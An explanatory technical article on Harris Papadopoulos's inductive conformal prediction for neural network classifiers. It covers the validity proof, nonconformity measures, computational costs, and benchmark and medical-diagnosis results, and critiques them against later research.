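# Harris Papadopoulos on inductive conformal prediction with neural networks

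## The guarantee of conformal prediction and why neural networks needed a cheaper version

Conformal prediction attaches a guaranteed error rate to a machine learning model's predictions. An ordinary classifier returns one label for a new case, and an ordinary regression model returns one number. A conformal predictor uses such a model to return a set of labels or an interval of numbers, with a user-chosen limit on how often the true answer falls outside it. Inductive conformal prediction (ICP), which much of the current literature calls split conformal prediction, needs less computation than the original method because it trains the model only once, on part of the data. It uses the rest to measure how large the model's errors usually are.

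Harris Papadopoulos, a computer scientist at Frederick University in Cyprus, helped to devise ICP at Royal Holloway, University of London. Papadopoulos received a doctorate there in 2004, according to Frederick University's *Academic Personnel Short Profile / Short CV*. Two papers from 2002 introduced the method, then called the "Inductive Confidence Machine". *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues) covered numerical predictions, and *Qualified predictions for large data sets in the case of pattern recognition* (Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman) covered classification. Surkov, Gammerman and Vovk published *Inductive Confidence Machine for pattern recognition* the same year without Papadopoulos, so credit for the idea belongs to a group.

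Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman later applied ICP to neural network classifiers in *Conformal prediction with Neural Networks* (2007). The fullest account is Papadopoulos's book chapter *Inductive Conformal Prediction* (2008). *Confidence Predictions for the Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (2009), by Papadopoulos, Gammerman and Vovk, applied the method to medicine, and papers from 2010 and 2011 extended it to regression networks.

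### The case against the alternatives

Papadopoulos opens the 2008 chapter with risky uses such as medical diagnosis and financial analysis. A doctor who is given only a label can't tell a safe prediction from a guess. If each prediction has a confidence value, a filter can accept those above some level and pass the rest to a person.

Bayesian methods already offered confidence values. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over possible explanations of the data that the user fixes in advance. They are optimal if the prior is correct, but Papadopoulos objects that with a wrong prior, a 95% region may contain the true label in far fewer than 95% of cases. Papadopoulos cites an experiment in *Comparing the Bayes and typicalness frameworks* by Melluish, Saunders and colleagues (2001), who add that the predictions themselves may stay good while the confidence values lose their theoretical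 basis. In *Hedging predictions in machine learning*, Gammerman and Vovk (2007) explain that this is dangerous because Bayesian output looks as good under a wrong model as under a right one, whereas conformal regions stay valid and grow, which a user can see.

Bayesian intervals can reach their target coverage, but they don't always. In *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025), Tailor, Correia and colleagues tested the Laplace approximation, which places a bell-shaped distribution around a trained network's parameters. On a large protein data set, its 99% intervals covered only 94.8% of the true values. On the Boston housing data, its 95% intervals covered 94.3%, within sampling error of the target, and were narrower than those of every conformal method in the comparison.

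The other alternative was the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which gives upper bounds on a model's probability of error. It needs only the i.i.d. assumption, which ICP also makes, that all examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Papadopoulos finds the bounds too loose to use unless the data are unusually clean, and objects that many contain large or unspecified constants. Gammerman and Vovk note that some of the tightest bounds exceed 1 even for fairly clean data, which makes them uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. These criticisms are fair for the bounds of the time, but they don't prove that the theory can't yield better ones.

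Papadopoulos also objects that PAC bounds concern the overall error rather than individual examples. This objection partly applies to conformal prediction too, because its guarantee is an average over cases, even though its regions differ from case to case. The guarantee also averages over all possible training sets, as Amann (2025) stresses in *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets*. By contrast, a PAC bound holds with high probability for the training set in hand, though it must be tight to be useful.

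### Scores, p-values and the proof

Conformal prediction tries out candidate labels. It needs an underlying algorithm, here a neural network, and a nonconformity measure, which scores how badly an example with a given label fits what the network has learned. For regression, the simplest such score is the distance between the network's prediction and the label.

ICP divides the training data into a proper training set, which trains the network, and a calibration set of q examples, which the network never sees in training. Each calibration example receives a score for its true label. For a new example the method computes a score for each candidate label Y and converts it into a p-value:

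p(Y) = (number of the q + 1 scores at least as large as the new example's score with label Y) / (q + 1)

The q + 1 scores belong to the q calibration examples and the new example. Suppose q is 99 and four calibration examples score at least as high as the new example with the label "grass". Counting the new example itself, that makes five scores out of 100, so the p-value for "grass" is 0.05. The user sets a significance level δ, the error rate they will accept, and the prediction region consists of all labels with a p-value above δ. The region therefore excludes "grass" at δ = 0.05 but includes it at δ = 0.01.

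A prediction region is valid if it misses the true label with probability at most δ. Papadopoulos and colleagues proved validity in five steps in their 2002 regression paper.

1. Hold the proper training set fixed. The trained network, and with it the nonconformity measure, is then a fixed function.
2. Take the q calibration examples and the new example with its true label. Under the i.i.d. assumption they are q + 1 independent draws from the same distribution.
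3. Suppose an observer sees these q + 1 examples in a heap, without their order. All orders are equally likely, so each example has the same chance, 1/(q + 1), of being the new one.
4. The true label's p-value is at most δ only if the new example's score is among the k highest, where k is δ(q + 1) rounded down. The chance of that is at most k/(q + 1), which is no more than δ.
5. The region misses the true label exactly when that p-value is at most δ. It therefore errs with probability at most δ.

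Ties do not break the guarantee, because equal scores are counted and raise the p-value. Without ties, the guarantee is also close to exact, because the probability of covering the true label is at most 1 − δ + 1/(q + 1), a bound stated in *Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS* (Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille, 2026). With 199 calibration examples, this probability exceeds 1 − δ by at most half a percentage point.

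Step 3 requires only that all orders of the examples are equally likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), a textbook of the modern theory, builds on this weaker condition, called exchangeability. If new patients come from a different population than the calibration patients, even exchangeability fails, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The probability in step 4 also takes into account the random draw of the calibration set. The same calibration set is used for every later prediction, so if its scores are unusually low, the error rate across those predictions will be too high. Papadopoulos therefore expects an error rate close to δ over many runs with different training and test sets, rather than in each run. Gammerman and Vovk have a stronger result for the on-line setting, where each true label arrives before the next prediction.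 In that setting, the share of errors is close to δ with high probability.

The proof does not require the network to be accurate or the scores to be sensible. Papadopoulos illustrates this with a measure that returns 1 for every example. All q + 1 scores are then equal, so every label has a p-value of 1 and the region contains every label. The region always includes the true label but gives no information about which one it is. If the predictor had to name a single label, it would have to pick one at random, with a confidence of 0%. A better network or measure can make the regions tighter, meaning smaller, but cannot improve the guarantee.

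### Two procedures and their costs

The original form, transductive or full conformal prediction, has no calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a model usually fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so scores on the training data are too low to judge new examples by. Transductive prediction corrects this by training on the new example as well, but because that example's label is unknown, the model has to be retrained for every candidate label. ICP avoids the problem by scoring only examples that the network has not trained on.

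In the table, l is the number of training examples, r is the number of new examples, and c is the number of possible labels. T(n) is the time to train on n examples, and A is the time to apply the trained model to one example. The running-time formulas are from Papadopoulos and ignore constant factors.

| | Transductive | Inductive |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | All l examples plus the new one with a candidate label | The l − q examples of the proper training set |
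| Scores behind each p-value | l + 1, all computed afresh for each candidate label | q fixed calibration scores plus the new example's |
| Number of trainings | r × c | 1 |
| Total cost | r × c × [T(l + 1) + (l + 1) × A] | T(l − q) + (q + r) × A |

The underlying algorithm on its own takes time T(l) + r × A, so ICP can be faster, as it trains on less data. It was faster on two of the chapter's three benchmark data sets, taking 1,077 seconds against 1,321 on Satellite and 11,418 against 16,569 on Shuttle. On Segment, the network needed more passes through the smaller training set, and ICP took 5,322 seconds against 4,982.

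Papadopoulos never ran the transductive form on these data. The chapter gives estimates, which one can rework by multiplying the number of test examples by the number of labels and the network's training time:

- Satellite: 2,000 × 6 × 1,321 seconds, or about 183 days.
- Shuttle: 14,500 × 7 × 16,569 seconds, or about 53 years.
- Segment: 2,310 × 7 × 498 seconds, or about 93 days. The 4,982 seconds cover ten separate trainings, so one takes about 498.

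The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that one computer runs the trainings one after another. No training depends on another, so a hundred machines would finish the Satellite trainings in two days. If each training took one second, one machine would need three hours and twenty minutes. So for small classifiers, the obstacle was partly the hardware of 2008. Regression is harder because every real number is a candidate label, and no amount of hardware can try them all.

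ICP is faster, but the network learns from fewer examples and each p-value rests on fewer scores. Papadopoulos calls the resulting loss of accuracy negligible. The 2002 regression paper compares interval widths directly, using kernel ridge regression (a penalised linear method extended to curves) on Boston house prices. The inductive intervals were narrower than those of an early transductive variant at every confidence level. Compared with a later variant, they were wider at 90% confidence (a median of 9.5 against 7.5, in thousands of dollars) and at 95% (11.8 against 9.3), but narrower at 99% (15.6 against 18.8). Intervals a quarter wider at the two lower levels are a noticeable loss of precision on a data set of some 500 houses, although Papadopoulos and colleagues judged the difference small.

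### Is ICP the only option for networks?

Papadopoulos concludes from estimates of the computation required that inductive conformal prediction is the only conformal method that can be used with neural networks. This was a reasonable practical judgement in 2008, but it no longer holds. Cross-conformal prediction, a later compromise, trains one model for each of several folds of the data and uses every example for calibration in turn. Training a handful of models is practical for many networks, although the general guarantee is weaker. Razafindrakoto and colleagues report that the proven coverage is roughly 1 − 2δ rather than the usual 1 − δ.

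A more direct challenge comes from Tailor and colleagues, who approximate the full method for regression after a single training run on all the data. Full conformal prediction needs to know how the network's errors would change if the training set also contained the new example with label y. They estimate the change without retraining, by shifting the trained parameters θ:

θ(y) ≈ θ + [(y − f) / (1 + h)] × H⁻¹φ

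Here f is the network's prediction for the new example, and φ is the gradient of that prediction with respect to the network's parameters. The Gauss-Newton matrix H approximates the curvature of the training loss, and h = φᵀH⁻¹φ measures how strongly training on the new example would affect the network's prediction for it. Training with a candidate label changes the network in proportion to the label's distance from f.

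They then replace the network with its linear approximation around θ, which makes every error a linear function of y. The new example's rank can change only at values of y where its error is the same size as another example's. Sorting these values gives the prediction region without a search over candidate labels. For ridge regression, the calculation is exact.

The gain is largest on small data sets. On a yacht data set of 308 examples, the approximate method's 99% intervals had an average width of 6.9, against 10.0 for ICP, and both covered at least 99% of the true values. The comparison somewhat disadvantages ICP, because Tailor and colleagues used half the training data for calibration, while Papadopoulos used 199 of 4,435 examples on Satellite. But setting aside even 99 examples for calibration would still take over a third of the yacht training set, leaving less data to train the network.

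The approximation loses the exact guarantee because the proof requires the network to treat the new example just like the others, and an estimated retraining does so only roughly. Tailor and colleagues acknowledge this, and the effect is visible in their results on larger data. On the protein set, the nominal 90% intervals covered only 87.5% of the true values, so they looked narrow partly because they covered too little. A variant that, like ICP, holds out a calibration set restores the guarantee but loses much of the advantage. Its 90% intervals were slightly narrower than ICP's on the protein data (12.7 against 13.0) and clearly wider on Boston housing (13.1 against 10.6).

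Tailor and colleagues point to a similar 2023 approximation by Martinez and colleagues for classification, the subject of the 2008 chapter. That approximation also lacks the exact guarantee. Amann's shortcut matches the coverage of full conformal prediction only as the sample grows, and only if the scores are stable, meaning one more training example barely changes them.

Razafindrakoto and colleagues apply the same idea to kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new example with the training examples, but they handle the approximation error differently. They train one predictor with an arbitrary provisional label for the new example. They then prove a limit on how much any other label could change each score, and use it to adjust the scores in favour of including each candidate label. The resulting region always contains the full conformal region, so its coverage is at least 1 − δ for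 any sample size. Under their basic assumptions, the region's extra width shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n training examples if the kernel is bounded and the penalty on complex predictors stays fixed.

Their proof relies on a convex training problem with a single best solution, which kernel methods have but neural networks generally don't. Getting the exact 1 − δ guarantee for a network from a single training run still requires holding data back, so Papadopoulos's claim stands to that extent.

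## How a neural network classifier is given confidence values and label sets

The size of a classifier's label sets depends partly on the nonconformity measure. Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman proposed two measures for neural network classifiers in *Conformal prediction with Neural Networks*, and Papadopoulos's 2008 chapter uses the same two. Both are calculated only from the outputs of a trained network.

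### From outputs to scores

A classification network typically has one output unit for each possible label. During training, the target is 1 for the unit of the true label and 0 for the others. The networks in the chapter end in a softmax layer, which makes the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The network predicts the label with the highest output.

An example fits a label well if that label's output is high and the other outputs are low. Papadopoulos considers the largest of the other outputs the most important, because it may come close to the output for the true label or even exceed it. For an assumed label u with output o, let m be the largest output among the other labels. The two measures are:

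difference score = m − o

ratio score = m / (o + γ), with γ ≥ 0

Suppose a network sorts outdoor images into grass, foliage and path, and its outputs for a new image are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

| Assumed label | Output o | Largest other output m | Difference score | Ratio score, γ = 0 | Ratio score, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.45 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Foliage | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 2.80 | 0.56 |
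| Path | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 14.00 | 0.67 |

The parameter γ controls how strongly the ratio score reacts to small changes in o. If the output for path fell to 0.025 and the output for foliage rose to 0.275, the score for path would double from 14 to 28 with γ = 0, but with γ = 1 it would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68. A larger γ therefore gives more weight to m. Papadopoulos lets the user choose γ to suit the data, but the user has to do so without looking at the calibration scores, because the validity proof holds only if the measure is fixed before calibration.

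Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* that p-values depend only on how the scores order the examples, not on the size of the scores. *Conformal Prediction Without Nonconformity Scores* starts from the same observation. Two measures therefore give different results only if they rank some examples differently.

With three labels, the measures can rank examples differently. A calibration example might have an output of 0.10 for its true label and 0.80 for a wrong one. It is then stranger than the new image with the label path under the difference measure (0.70 against 0.65) and under the ratio measure with γ = 1 (0.73 against 0.67), but less strange under the ratio measure with γ = 0 (8 against 14). This calibration example therefore raises the p-value of path under the first two measures but not under the third.

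With two labels and softmax outputs, m is always 1 − o, so the difference score becomes 1 − 2o and the ratio score becomes (1 − o)/(o + γ). Both fall as o rises, so they rank examples identically whatever the value of γ. The choice of measure matters only when there are at least three labels.

### From scores to label sets

Suppose the calibration set has 199 examples and the user chooses the difference measure. Sixty calibration examples score at least −0.45, seven score at least 0.45, and one scores at least 0.65. Adding the new example to each count gives the p-values:

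- Grass: 61/200 = 0.305
- Foliage: 8/200 = 0.04
- Path: 2/200 = 0.01

The user can ask for a label set. At the 95% confidence level, the set contains only grass, the one label with a p-value above 0.05. At 99%, it contains grass and foliage. Path is left out because its p-value is exactly 0.01, and it would need to be higher.

Alternatively, the user can ask for a single label with its confidence and credibility. The prediction here is grass, which has the largest p-value. Its confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value, or 96%, and its credibility is its own p-value, 30.5%.

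The example also shows why Papadopoulos uses calibration sets of 100n − 1 examples, such as 99, 199 or 999. Adding the new example makes the total a multiple of 100, so a p-value can be exactly 0.01 or 0.05. With 198 calibration examples and the same counts, path would have a p-value of 2/199, just above 0.01, and would enter the 99% set. Only a p-value of 1/199 would then exclude a label, so the method would limit errors to about 0.5% when the user had accepted 1%. With fewer than 99 calibration examples, no p-value could be as low as 0.01, and every 99% set would contain all the labels.

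P-values can also tie, since with 199 calibration examples they come in steps of 0.005. If no calibration score lay between −0.45 and 0.45, grass and foliage would have the same p-value. In *Confidence Predictions for the Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain*, Papadopoulos and colleagues break ties by choosing the label with the smallest nonconformity score, here grass. Under both measures, the label with the highest output always has the smallest score. The method therefore always predicts the same label as the network, and any loss of accuracy comes from training the network on fewer examples.

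### What a confidence of 96% means

The softmax output, which is 0.70 for grass, comes from the network alone, while confidence also depends on the network's performance on the calibration set. If 39 calibration examples had scored at least 0.45, instead of seven, the p-value of foliage would be 0.20. Confidence would then drop to 80%, although the network's outputs for the new image would be the same. The p-values aren't probabilities of the labels, since they add up to only 0.355 in the example.

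Papadopoulos comes close to reading 96% as the probability that grass is correct, though the method's guarantee does not establish this. If a label has a p-value of at most δ, then either the label is false or an event with a probability of at most δ has occurred. If δ is set to the second largest p-value, 0.04, this applies to every label except grass, so the probability that one of those labels is true appears to be at most 4%. Papadopoulos concedes that this is "an informal argument", because δ depends on the observed examples and the guarantee requires the user to fix it in advance.

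The guarantee does imply a weaker statement about any confidence level fixed beforehand, such as 99%. A prediction can be wrong with a confidence of at least 99% only if the true label has a p-value of at most 0.01, which happens with a probability of at most 1%. This limit applies to all predictions together, so if only a tenth of them reach 99% confidence, up to 10% of that tenth could be wrong. That is a problem for Papadopoulos's proposal to filter predictions by confidence, since the accepted predictions may have a higher error rate than their confidence implies.

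Label sets have the same limitation. Boman (2026) notes in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* that one cannot state the probability that a specific set contains the true label.

*Reliable Probabilistic Classification with Neural Networks* (Papadopoulos, 2023) estimates such probabilities with a different method, Venn prediction. It groups examples by the network's outputs and calculates how common each label is in the new example's group. Because the new example's label is unknown, the method retrains the network once for each possible label. A label's lowest and highest frequencies across these runs give a range for its probability, such as 0.8 to 0.9. Under the i.i.d. assumption, these ranges are well calibrated, apart from statistical fluctuations. But the retraining requires the extra computation that ICP avoids.

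### Low credibility and empty sets

The credibility of 30.5% means that the new image, labelled as grass, is not unusual, because 60 of the 199 calibration examples fit their true labels no better. According to Papadopoulos, a very low credibility means that the training set is not random or that the new example is not representative of it. Vovk and colleagues likewise describe it as a warning that the object is unusual. Under the i.i.d. assumption, credibility is 5% or less in at most 5% of cases, because it is never lower than the p-value of the true label.

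Without credibility, the confidence value can mislead. For example, a very accurate network might have 199 calibration scores, all below −0.5, and give outputs of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 for a new image. The difference scores are then −0.03, 0.03 and 0.05. All three are higher than every calibration score, so each label has a p-value of 1/200. The predicted label has a confidence of 99.5% even though the three outputs are nearly equal, and only its credibility of 0.5% shows that there is a problem.

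Some unusual objects still get high credibility, because both measures use only the network's outputs. Melki, Diallo and colleagues (2024), in *The Penalized Inverse Probability Measure for Conformal Classification*, point out that networks tend to give their highest outputs to completely wrong labels when the input is an anomaly. If a network's output for the label "grass" were 0.99 on a picture of a cat, the score for that label would be very low and the credibility high.

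A label set is empty when credibility is at or below δ. In the worked example, this happens once the user accepts an error rate of 30.5% or more. Papadopoulos counts every empty set as an error, since it cannot contain the true label.

Empty sets often result from the chosen level and provide little information about the object. Aleksandrova and Chertov (2021), in *Impact of Model-Agnostic Nonconformity Functions on Efficiency of Conformal Classifiers*, explain that they appear when δ exceeds the classifier's error rate. Suppose a network is wrong in 3% of cases and the user sets δ to 10%. If there are few ties among the nonconformity scores, about 10% of the sets will miss the true label. Every non-empty set contains the network's prediction, so non-empty sets can account for at most 3 of those 10 percentage points. The other 7 must come from empty sets. A user who doesn't want empty sets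 can choose a smaller δ or fill each one with the network's prediction, which can only reduce the number of errors.

### How the measures compare

Johansson, Linusson and colleagues (2017), in *Model-agnostic nonconformity functions for conformal classification*, compared the difference measure, which they call "margin", with the simpler inverse probability measure, 1 − o, which uses only the output o for the assumed label. They tested both on 21 data sets, using single neural networks and ensembles of networks. The difference measure produced more sets with exactly one label, while inverse probability produced smaller sets on average.

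The formulas probably explain why. Suppose the cut-off for the difference score at the 95% level is 0.40, so a label enters the set if its output is within 0.40 of the highest. If the highest output is 0.75, no other label can qualify, because the remaining outputs add up to only 0.25. But if it is 0.40 or less, every label qualifies, even one with an output of zero. Under inverse probability, the required output is the same for every object. If that output is 0.20, no set can contain more than five labels, however many labels the problem has.

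Aleksandrova and Chertov extended the comparison to eight types of classifier on nine of the 21 data sets, with error rates from 1% to 20%. Where the measures differed, the earlier pattern held in most cases and was never reversed. In the exceptions, one measure was better on both counts. The difference measure was better on both for nearest-neighbour classifiers on almost every data set, and for most classifiers on the Balance data set. Inverse probability was better on both in only two of the combinations tested. When the classifiers were very accurate, the choice of measure made little difference.

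Having more single-label sets is not always better. Aleksandrova and Chertov found that 98% of single-label sets contained the true label on the easy Iris data, but only 50% did on a data set of white wines. The sets as a whole still met the required error rate, since the guarantee applies to all sets together and not to single-label sets separately.

They also combined the two measures. The combined method normally uses the inverse probability set. If that set has several labels or none, and the difference measure run at half the error rate gives exactly one label, the method uses that label instead. It never did worse than inverse probability alone, and its average error rates stayed within the chosen limits. However, it has not been proven valid at level δ. Since either set may be wrong, the general limit on its error rate is δ + δ/2.

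Melki and colleagues found the same trade-off with a deeper network and 13 labels for images of crops and weeds. At 90% confidence, the difference measure gave a single label for more than half the images, the highest share of any measure, but its sets were considerably larger on average. Inverse probability gave the smallest sets. As a compromise, they propose a measure that adds to 1 − o every higher output divided by its rank. In the worked example, the label path would score 0.95 + 0.70/1 + 0.25/2, or about 1.78. This measure gave a single label for around half the images, and its other sets had two or three labels on average. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) also introduces a score meant to produce single-label sets.

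None of these comparisons includes Papadopoulos's ratio measure by name, but Boman's benchmark tests an equivalent of it. Boman applies the difference measure both to softmax outputs and to logits, the raw values that softmax converts into outputs. The ratio of two softmax outputs is e raised to the difference between their logits, so the logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio score with γ = 0, and the two rank all examples identically.

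The table gives Boman's average set sizes for ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, over error rates from 0.1% up to the network's own error rate.

| Data set | Number of labels | Difference of softmax outputs | Difference of logits (equivalent to the ratio with γ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 166.2 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 16.3 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 1.15 |

With many labels, the ratio measure is therefore far better than the difference measure, provided γ is small. With γ = 1, the ratio score, like the difference score, can never exceed the highest output, so a cut-off above that output would again include every label in the set.

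Some other measures do better still. The best on ImageNet had an average of 7.6, and the best on CIFAR-100 had 2.8, less than half the figure for the logit difference. The best CIFAR-100 measure uses the network's internal features instead of its outputs to calculate how far an image lies from the average calibration image with the same label. Boman found no measure that was best for every network and data set.

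## What the classification experiments found

Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman tried the method on three public data sets and then on hospital records. *Conformal prediction with Neural Networks* and Papadopoulos's 2008 chapter report the same figures for the public data, so they count as one experiment.

### Accuracy on the Statlog benchmarks

The public data sets come from Statlog, a project that compared classification algorithms on large real-world problems. The networks were small, with one hidden layer of 11 to 23 units. ICP and the plain network used the same settings.

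| | Satellite | Shuttle | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Recognise 6 soil conditions in satellite images | Choose among 7 sets of actions, given the conditions in a space shuttle | Recognise 7 surfaces, such as grass or brick, in outdoor images |
| Attributes per example | 36 | 9 | 18 |
| Training examples | 4,435 | 43,500 | 2,079 |
| Calibration examples among them | 199 | 999 | 199 |
| Test examples | 2,000 | 14,500 | 231 in each of ten rounds |
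| Error rate of the plain network | 10.24% | 0.0414% | 3.20% |
| Error rate with ICP | 10.40% | 0.0414% | 3.46% |

Segment has only 2,310 images, so Papadopoulos divided them into ten equal parts and used each part once as the test set.

Holding back the calibration examples reduced accuracy very little. On Segment, the network made 80 mistakes instead of 74. On Satellite, the difference was about three images in 2,000, and on Shuttle both networks made six mistakes in 14,500 cases. Papadopoulos observes that the loss of accuracy shrinks as the data set grows. That makes sense, since calibration used almost a tenth of the training data on Segment and only 2% on Shuttle, but differences of a few images could also be chance. ICP had a lower error rate than six other algorithms on Shuttle and Segment. On Satellite, only the nearest-neighbour method did better, with an error rate of 9.45%.

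Papadopoulos also treats the plain network's error rates as those of transductive prediction, which was too slow to run on these data. This is plausible for single predictions, because one extra training example should barely change a network. But it remains an assumption, and it doesn't cover label sets, which might have been smaller under transductive prediction because that method holds no data back.

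### Sets with several labels and empty sets

The table shows the results for the difference measure. Errors include empty sets.

| Data set | Confidence level | Errors | Empty | Several labels | One label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 99% | 1.11% | 0.00% | 39.28% | 60.72% |
| | 95% | 4.67% | 0.00% | 15.58% | 84.42% |
| | 90% | 9.59% | 0.82% | 3.02% | 96.16% |
| Shuttle | 99% | 0.77% | 0.77% | 0.00% | 99.23% |
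| | 95% | 6.48% | 6.48% | 0.00% | 93.52% |
| | 90% | 10.92% | 10.92% | 0.00% | 89.08% |
| Segment | 99% | 0.95% | 0.00% | 9.31% | 90.69% |
| | 95% | 3.68% | 1.04% | 1.25% | 97.71% |
| | 90% | 6.71% | 5.32% | 0.00% | 94.68% |

The ratio measure gave similar results. Its largest advantage was on Satellite at the 95% level, where 14.30% of the sets had several labels instead of 15.58%. Papadopoulos does not report which value of γ produced these figures.

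On Satellite, 39% of the sets at the 99% level contain several labels. Some of these are unavoidable because the network's prediction is wrong for 10.40% of the images, and every non-empty set includes that prediction. For those images, a set can include the correct label only if it has several labels, so an error rate of 1.11% requires such sets for at least 9.29% of the images. The actual share is about four times as high because the wrong predictions can't be identified exactly from the network's outputs, so many correct predictions get extra labels too.

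The prediction sets for the other 61% of the images contain a single label, and these labels are much more reliable than the network's predictions as a whole. Even if every error fell on one of these sets, only 1.8% of them would be wrong, so they suit the filter that Papadopoulos proposes.

Shuttle shows the opposite pattern. No set has more than one label, and there are about as many errors as empty sets. The network's own error rate, 0.04%, is far below every rate the user accepted, so empty sets, which count as errors, make up the difference. At the 99% level, 111 or 112 of the 14,500 sets are empty. At least five of the network's six mistakes are on examples with empty sets, because the numbers of errors and empty sets differ by at most one. The empty sets pick out the doubtful cases, but in more than a hundred of them the network's answer was correct.

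Raising the confidence level would help only up to 99.9%, because with 999 calibration examples no p-value can be lower than 0.1%. That is more than twice the network's error rate. An error limit as low as the network's rate would require about 2,400 calibration examples.

On the Segment data set, some prediction sets contain several labels and none are empty at the 99% confidence level. At the 90% level, some are empty and none contain several labels. The change occurs as the accepted error rate passes the network's own error rate of 3.46%.

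### Why 6.48% errors need not contradict the guarantee

On the Shuttle dataset, 6.48% of the prediction sets at the 95% confidence level missed the true label, more than the expected 5%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets, not for each one.

With 999 calibration examples, a set at the 95% level misses the true label when the new example scores higher than the 50th highest calibration score. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calculated how likely an unlucky calibration set is to make this cut-off too low. Let E be some error rate above the target, and consider the share E of all possible examples with the highest scores. The error rate exceeds E only if fewer than k calibration examples belong to that share, where k is δ(q + 1) rounded down. Without ties, this gives:

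P(error rate > E) = P(at most k − 1 successes in q independent trials, each with probability E)

For Shuttle, q is 999, k is 50 and E is 0.0648, and the probability is about 2%.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) models the same variation with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions. Here the coverage, the share of sets that contain the true label, follows Beta(950, 50), which has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. The finite test set raises the standard deviation of the measured error rate to about 0.71 points, so the 6.48% error rate is about two standard deviations above the target.

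A result this high is unusual, but as one of nine error rates in the table, it is weak evidence against the guarantee. The other two Shuttle results are within one standard deviation of their targets, but all three use the same calibration set, so they don't provide independent support. New calibration sets would have settled the question. The Shuttle figures probably come from a single run, since an error rate of 0.0414% corresponds to exactly six mistakes. The Satellite figures must be averages over several runs, since 10.24% of 2,000 images is not a whole number.

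The largest gap between target and result was on Segment, which had 6.71% errors at the 90% confidence level, fewer than the 10% allowed. The standard deviation for one calibration set of 199 examples is 2.1 percentage points, so ten independent calibration sets should have averaged closer to 10%. However, any two of the ten rounds shared eight ninths of their training data, so their calibration sets may have overlapped.

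Vovk's formula also lets a user plan for this variation. At the 95% confidence level, 19 out of 20 calibration sets of 999 examples give an error rate below about 6.2%, compared with about 7.8% for sets of 199. A user with 999 examples who wants an error rate of at most 5% with their particular calibration set can set δ to 3.9%. This works for about 19 out of 20 calibration sets, but it makes the label sets larger.

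### Diagnosing acute abdominal pain

In the 2009 study, Papadopoulos and colleagues applied the method to a harder problem, using the records of 6,387 patients admitted to hospital with acute abdominal pain. Each record lists 33 symptoms, which they encoded as 135 yes-or-no attributes, and the network had to choose among nine diagnostic groups. One group, non-specific abdominal pain, contains everyone who did not fit the other eight. The correct diagnoses took account of later information, including the results of surgery.

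The training set had 4,387 patients, including 299 used for calibration, and the test set had 2,000. The researchers drew ten calibration sets and trained ten networks with each, so the results are means of 100 runs.

| Method | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Physicians' preliminary diagnoses | 76% |
| Plain neural network | 75.87% |
| Neural network with ICP | 75.74% |
| Simple Bayes | 74% |
| Proper Bayes | 65% |
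| Classification tree | 65% |

The loss from ICP corresponds to fewer than three patients in 2,000. The network also did about as well as the physicians, though diagnosing every test patient with non-specific pain would have been right 45% of the time.

The next table gives the label sets for the difference measure.

| Confidence level | One diagnosis | Several diagnoses | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
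| 99% | 23.76% | 76.24% | 0.95% |
| 95% | 46.62% | 53.38% | 4.10% |
| 90% | 62.38% | 37.62% | 8.59% |
| 80% | 82.22% | 17.78% | 16.94% |

Papadopoulos and colleagues consider it a good result that 95% confidence required more than one diagnosis for only about half the patients. The single diagnoses support this view, since at most 8.8% of them were wrong at the 95% level, compared with 24% of the network's predictions overall. The results for the other half are harder to judge because the study does not report how many diagnoses their sets contained. A doctor could use a set of two to guide further tests but would learn nothing from a set of all nine.

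The error rate was below the limit at every level, and three percentage points below it at the 80% level. All 100 runs used the same 2,000 test patients, so a group slightly easier to classify than average would have lowered all four error rates.

### How an overall error rate can hide a rare disease

The guarantee covers all patients together, so errors can fall mostly in one group. Vovk gives the example of a predictor that is valid at the 5% level but errs for 10% of men and no women.

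The same could happen with diseases. Only 31 of the 2,000 test patients had pancreatitis and 42 had a perforated peptic ulcer. At the 95% level, the method could miss all 73 and still be within its limit of 100 errors. Papadopoulos and colleagues give no error rates for individual diseases, so we can't tell whether anything like this happened. The training set gives reason to expect some imbalance, since it contained only 65 patients with pancreatitis and 1,941 with non-specific pain. A network trained on few cases of a disease may give it low outputs even when it is the true diagnosis. The cut-off depends mainly on the common diagnoses, so it would then often exclude the rare one.

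Papadopoulos and colleagues called the large differences in class size "undesirable" and planned to repeat the experiment with a training set balanced by random resampling. Balancing might help the network recognise rare diseases, but it would not guarantee an error rate for any of them. The calibration patients would need to keep their natural mix of diseases, because otherwise they would not be exchangeable with new patients and the guarantee on the overall error rate would no longer hold.

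Vovk's remedy is to calibrate each class separately. The p-value of a label then depends only on calibration examples with that label:

p(Y) = (number of calibration examples with label Y that score at least as high as the new example with label Y, plus 1) / (number of calibration examples with label Y, plus 1)

The validity proof now applies within each class, so the probability of missing pancreatitis in a patient who has it is at most δ. The network doesn't need retraining.

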